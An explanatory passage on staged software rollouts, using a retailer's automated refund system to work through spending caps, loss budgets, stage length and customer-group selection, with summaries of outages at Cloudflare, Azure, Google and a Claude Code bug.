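At 5% exposure, a healthy version pays out about $2,030 an hour. The retailer could cap payouts at $3,000 an hour, the amount the version would pay if it approved all 60 claims, and at $60,000 for the whole 25-hour stage. The hourly cap would block a $50 refund that a bug had turned into $5,000. If a routing mistake sent every claim to the faulty version, payouts would reach the hourly cap in about four minutes.

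The hourly cap alone would allow $180,000 of payments over an unattended 60-hour weekend. The total cap limits them to $60,000, some of which would go to customers who deserved it.

All the workers have to share one set of totals. If each of 20 workers kept its own, the real hourly cap would be $60,000. The program also has to add each payment to the totals before sending it, or two workers could both spend the last $50:

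```
before each payment:
    take the lock
    if the payment would exceed the hourly or total cap:
        hold it and tell staff
    else:
        add it to both totals
        send it
    release the lock
```

If the provider does not confirm a payment, the amount should stay in the totals until staff know what happened.

Without a low cap, even a gradual change can do a lot of damage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a faulty change withdrew these blocks step by step, removing about 1,100 of 4,306 (25%) in 50 minutes before engineers reversed it. ITPro's *Cloudflare outage explained* adds that the fault was in a new automatic clean-up task, part of Cloudflare's programme to make changes safer.

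The task withdrew an average of about 22 blocks a minute. At that rate, a cap of 20 an hour would have stopped it in about a minute, and staff could have approved larger clean-ups. AWS plans a similar limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove. Reversing the change did not restore the blocks already withdrawn, and the last ones came back more than four hours later.

#### Using a loss budget to set the next stage

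Li and colleagues use a budget to decide how fast to expand. The operator chooses the most it is willing to lose and an acceptable chance of losing more, such as 5%. After each stage, the method estimates the loss so far and picks the largest next stage that satisfies both limits, or a stage with no users if the budget is used up.

A simplified version for a $2,000 budget might go like this:

1. The retailer assumes an error rate of up to 10%, so each decision could cost $5 on average. The first stage can therefore have 400 decisions.
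2. Those 400 decisions produce four errors, which cost $200 and leave $1,800.
3. The retailer can now be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2.3%, or $1.14 a decision. The next stage can have about 1,570 decisions.

The real method counts only the loss compared with the old version and allows for chance variation within each stage. It expands the new version to at most half of users, the split that gives the most precise comparison. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sets the same limit and uses a separate calculation for the final expansion to all users. Both methods depend on measuring the harm, so the retailer still needs hard caps for errors that go undetected.

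### How faults escape the limit

#### A stage that never meets the triggering case

If the new version fails only on Christmas gift returns, a trial in June will not find the fault, even if it runs all month. Similarly, the code that caused Google's June 2025 outage never ran during its gradual release, so the release did not reveal the fault.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from March 2026. To make idle sessions resume faster, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete its older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it delete that reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent repeatedly lost its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or staff use, and took over a week to find the cause.

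The retailer can list unusual types of claim and continue the stage until several of each have come in. For types too rare to wait for, staff can submit invented claims whose payouts go to a test account.

#### First users who differ from the rest

Many companies try new software on their own employees first. In the Claude Code case, some Anthropic staff used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The company has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

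The retailer's employees would also be poor test customers for the refund system, because they know the policy, write clear claims and have a strong reason not to defraud their employer.

#### Something that every group shares

A fault can spread from a small group to everyone through shared data. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how this happened with a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise bots. Engineers were changing the permissions on a database one part at a time. In the parts they had changed, a query returned duplicate rows, which made the file too large for the servers to read.

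Cloudflare made the database change gradually, but it generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network at once. Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had answered the query, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack, and they needed about three hours to restore most traffic.

The refund system could fail in the same way if the new version added names to a list of suspected fraudsters that the old version also reads. A mistake on 5% of claims could then cause wrong refusals across all claims. During the trial, the new version should write to its own copy of the list.

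Staged updates can also overload a service they share. Microsoft had paused updates to some of its network gateways, which connect customers' systems to its cloud. Azure (2026) reports that when the pause expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways overwhelmed the service that supplies their settings, and the incident affected 33 regions. Some gateways also passed their health check before they recovered their settings. The update then moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both gateways.

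#### Errors that surface late

A stage can end before its errors appear. On 29 October 2025, incompatible settings passed every health check in Azure Front Door's staged release. Servers crashed only later, during a background clean-up. Tiwari and colleagues explain that by then the release had overwritten the "last known good" settings that engineers would have used to recover.

Microsoft changed the servers to finish this processing before the release moves to the next stage, so each stage can detect such a fault within ten seconds. It also designed a separate process, Food Taster, that loads new settings before the servers carrying traffic do. While building these protections, Microsoft slowed the release of customers' settings to about 45 minutes. It later reported that the work was complete.

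Suppose wrong refunds are discovered only after three days. If the retailer moves the version from 5% to full exposure after one day with no detected errors, it loses $295,200 before it discovers the first error. If it keeps the version at 5% for all three days, it loses $21,600. A stage should therefore last longer than the slowest common type of error takes to appear.

### Release by customer group

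Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software goes first to the company's employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. Cloudflare has since begun running separate copies of Workers, its platform for running customers' programs, for different groups. One copy serves only free customers, who get each change first. The most critical groups get changes more slowly.

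Cloudflare started this release process more than 50 times in one week. If a change breaks Workers, Cloudflare expects it to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system automatically reverses it. A crash in one of the separate copies does not take down the others.

This arrangement puts most of the risk from new software on free customers. Cloudflare could reply that they also get improvements first, and that a sudden release to everyone would expose them too. But if the alarm goes off only after a fixed number of errors, a smaller group would face a fault for longer. In the refund example, the first 5% of customers would face the faulty version for 80 minutes before the alarm, compared with four minutes if everyone had it. Free customers, such as a charity whose donation page stops working, may also have a lot to lose.

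Choosing a new group at random each time would spread the risk. If each release starts with a random 5% of customers, a customer goes first in one release out of 20 on average, while members of a fixed group go first every time. Cloudflare's approach seems reasonable for faults that the company can reverse within minutes, provided free customers know about the approach, but it would be harder to defend for errors that do lasting harm.

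The retailer has no free customers, so it should choose the first group at random, which also makes that group more representative. Staff should check every refusal in the first stage, because a wrong refusal costs the customer money, while a wrong refund mainly costs the retailer.

### The cost of going slowly

A slow release also has a cost if the new version is better. Suppose it would cut the normal error rate from 1% to 0.5%, saving $300 an hour at full exposure. A 25-hour stage at 5% exposure gives up 95% of that saving, or $7,125.

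Whether the stage is worth the cost depends on how quickly the retailer would otherwise find a fault.

| How the retailer finds the fault | What a 5% stage saves if the version is faulty | Chance of a fault that justifies a 25-hour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after eight errors, half-hour response | $2,850 | Above 71% |
| Daily review | $136,800 | Above 5% |

With a good alarm, a 25-hour stage is far too long for this fault. A two-hour stage would catch it about nine times in ten and give up $570, which is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above roughly 17%. The longer stage makes sense for rare faults, or where nobody can judge the decisions quickly.

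A slow rollout can also hurt customers by delaying improvements. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tested ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Each version started with 1% of traffic. Over successive versions, customers' rating of the AI service rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who got help without a person rose by 29 points. Customers who were still on the old system missed those improvements.

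Nubank found that versions with fewer failures in offline tests generally got better ratings from real customers. Good offline tests could therefore shorten live trials by eliminating weak versions first. But the comparison covers only a few versions at one company, and customer satisfaction is a poor measure of rare, expensive errors.

Delay does the most harm when a change fixes a security problem, such as the React flaw that Cloudflare was rushing to block in December 2025. Even then, trying the change on a small group of servers for a minute adds little delay.

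The retailer can reduce the cost of delay by running the new version at 5% for two hours and at 25% for another five before enabling it fully. The second step alone provides 1,500 decisions, enough for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one claim in 500. The retailer gives up $1,695 this way instead of $7,125. Seven hours is too short to catch errors that take three days to surface, so the retailer should keep spending caps in place after full enablement and raise them to match the larger number of claims.
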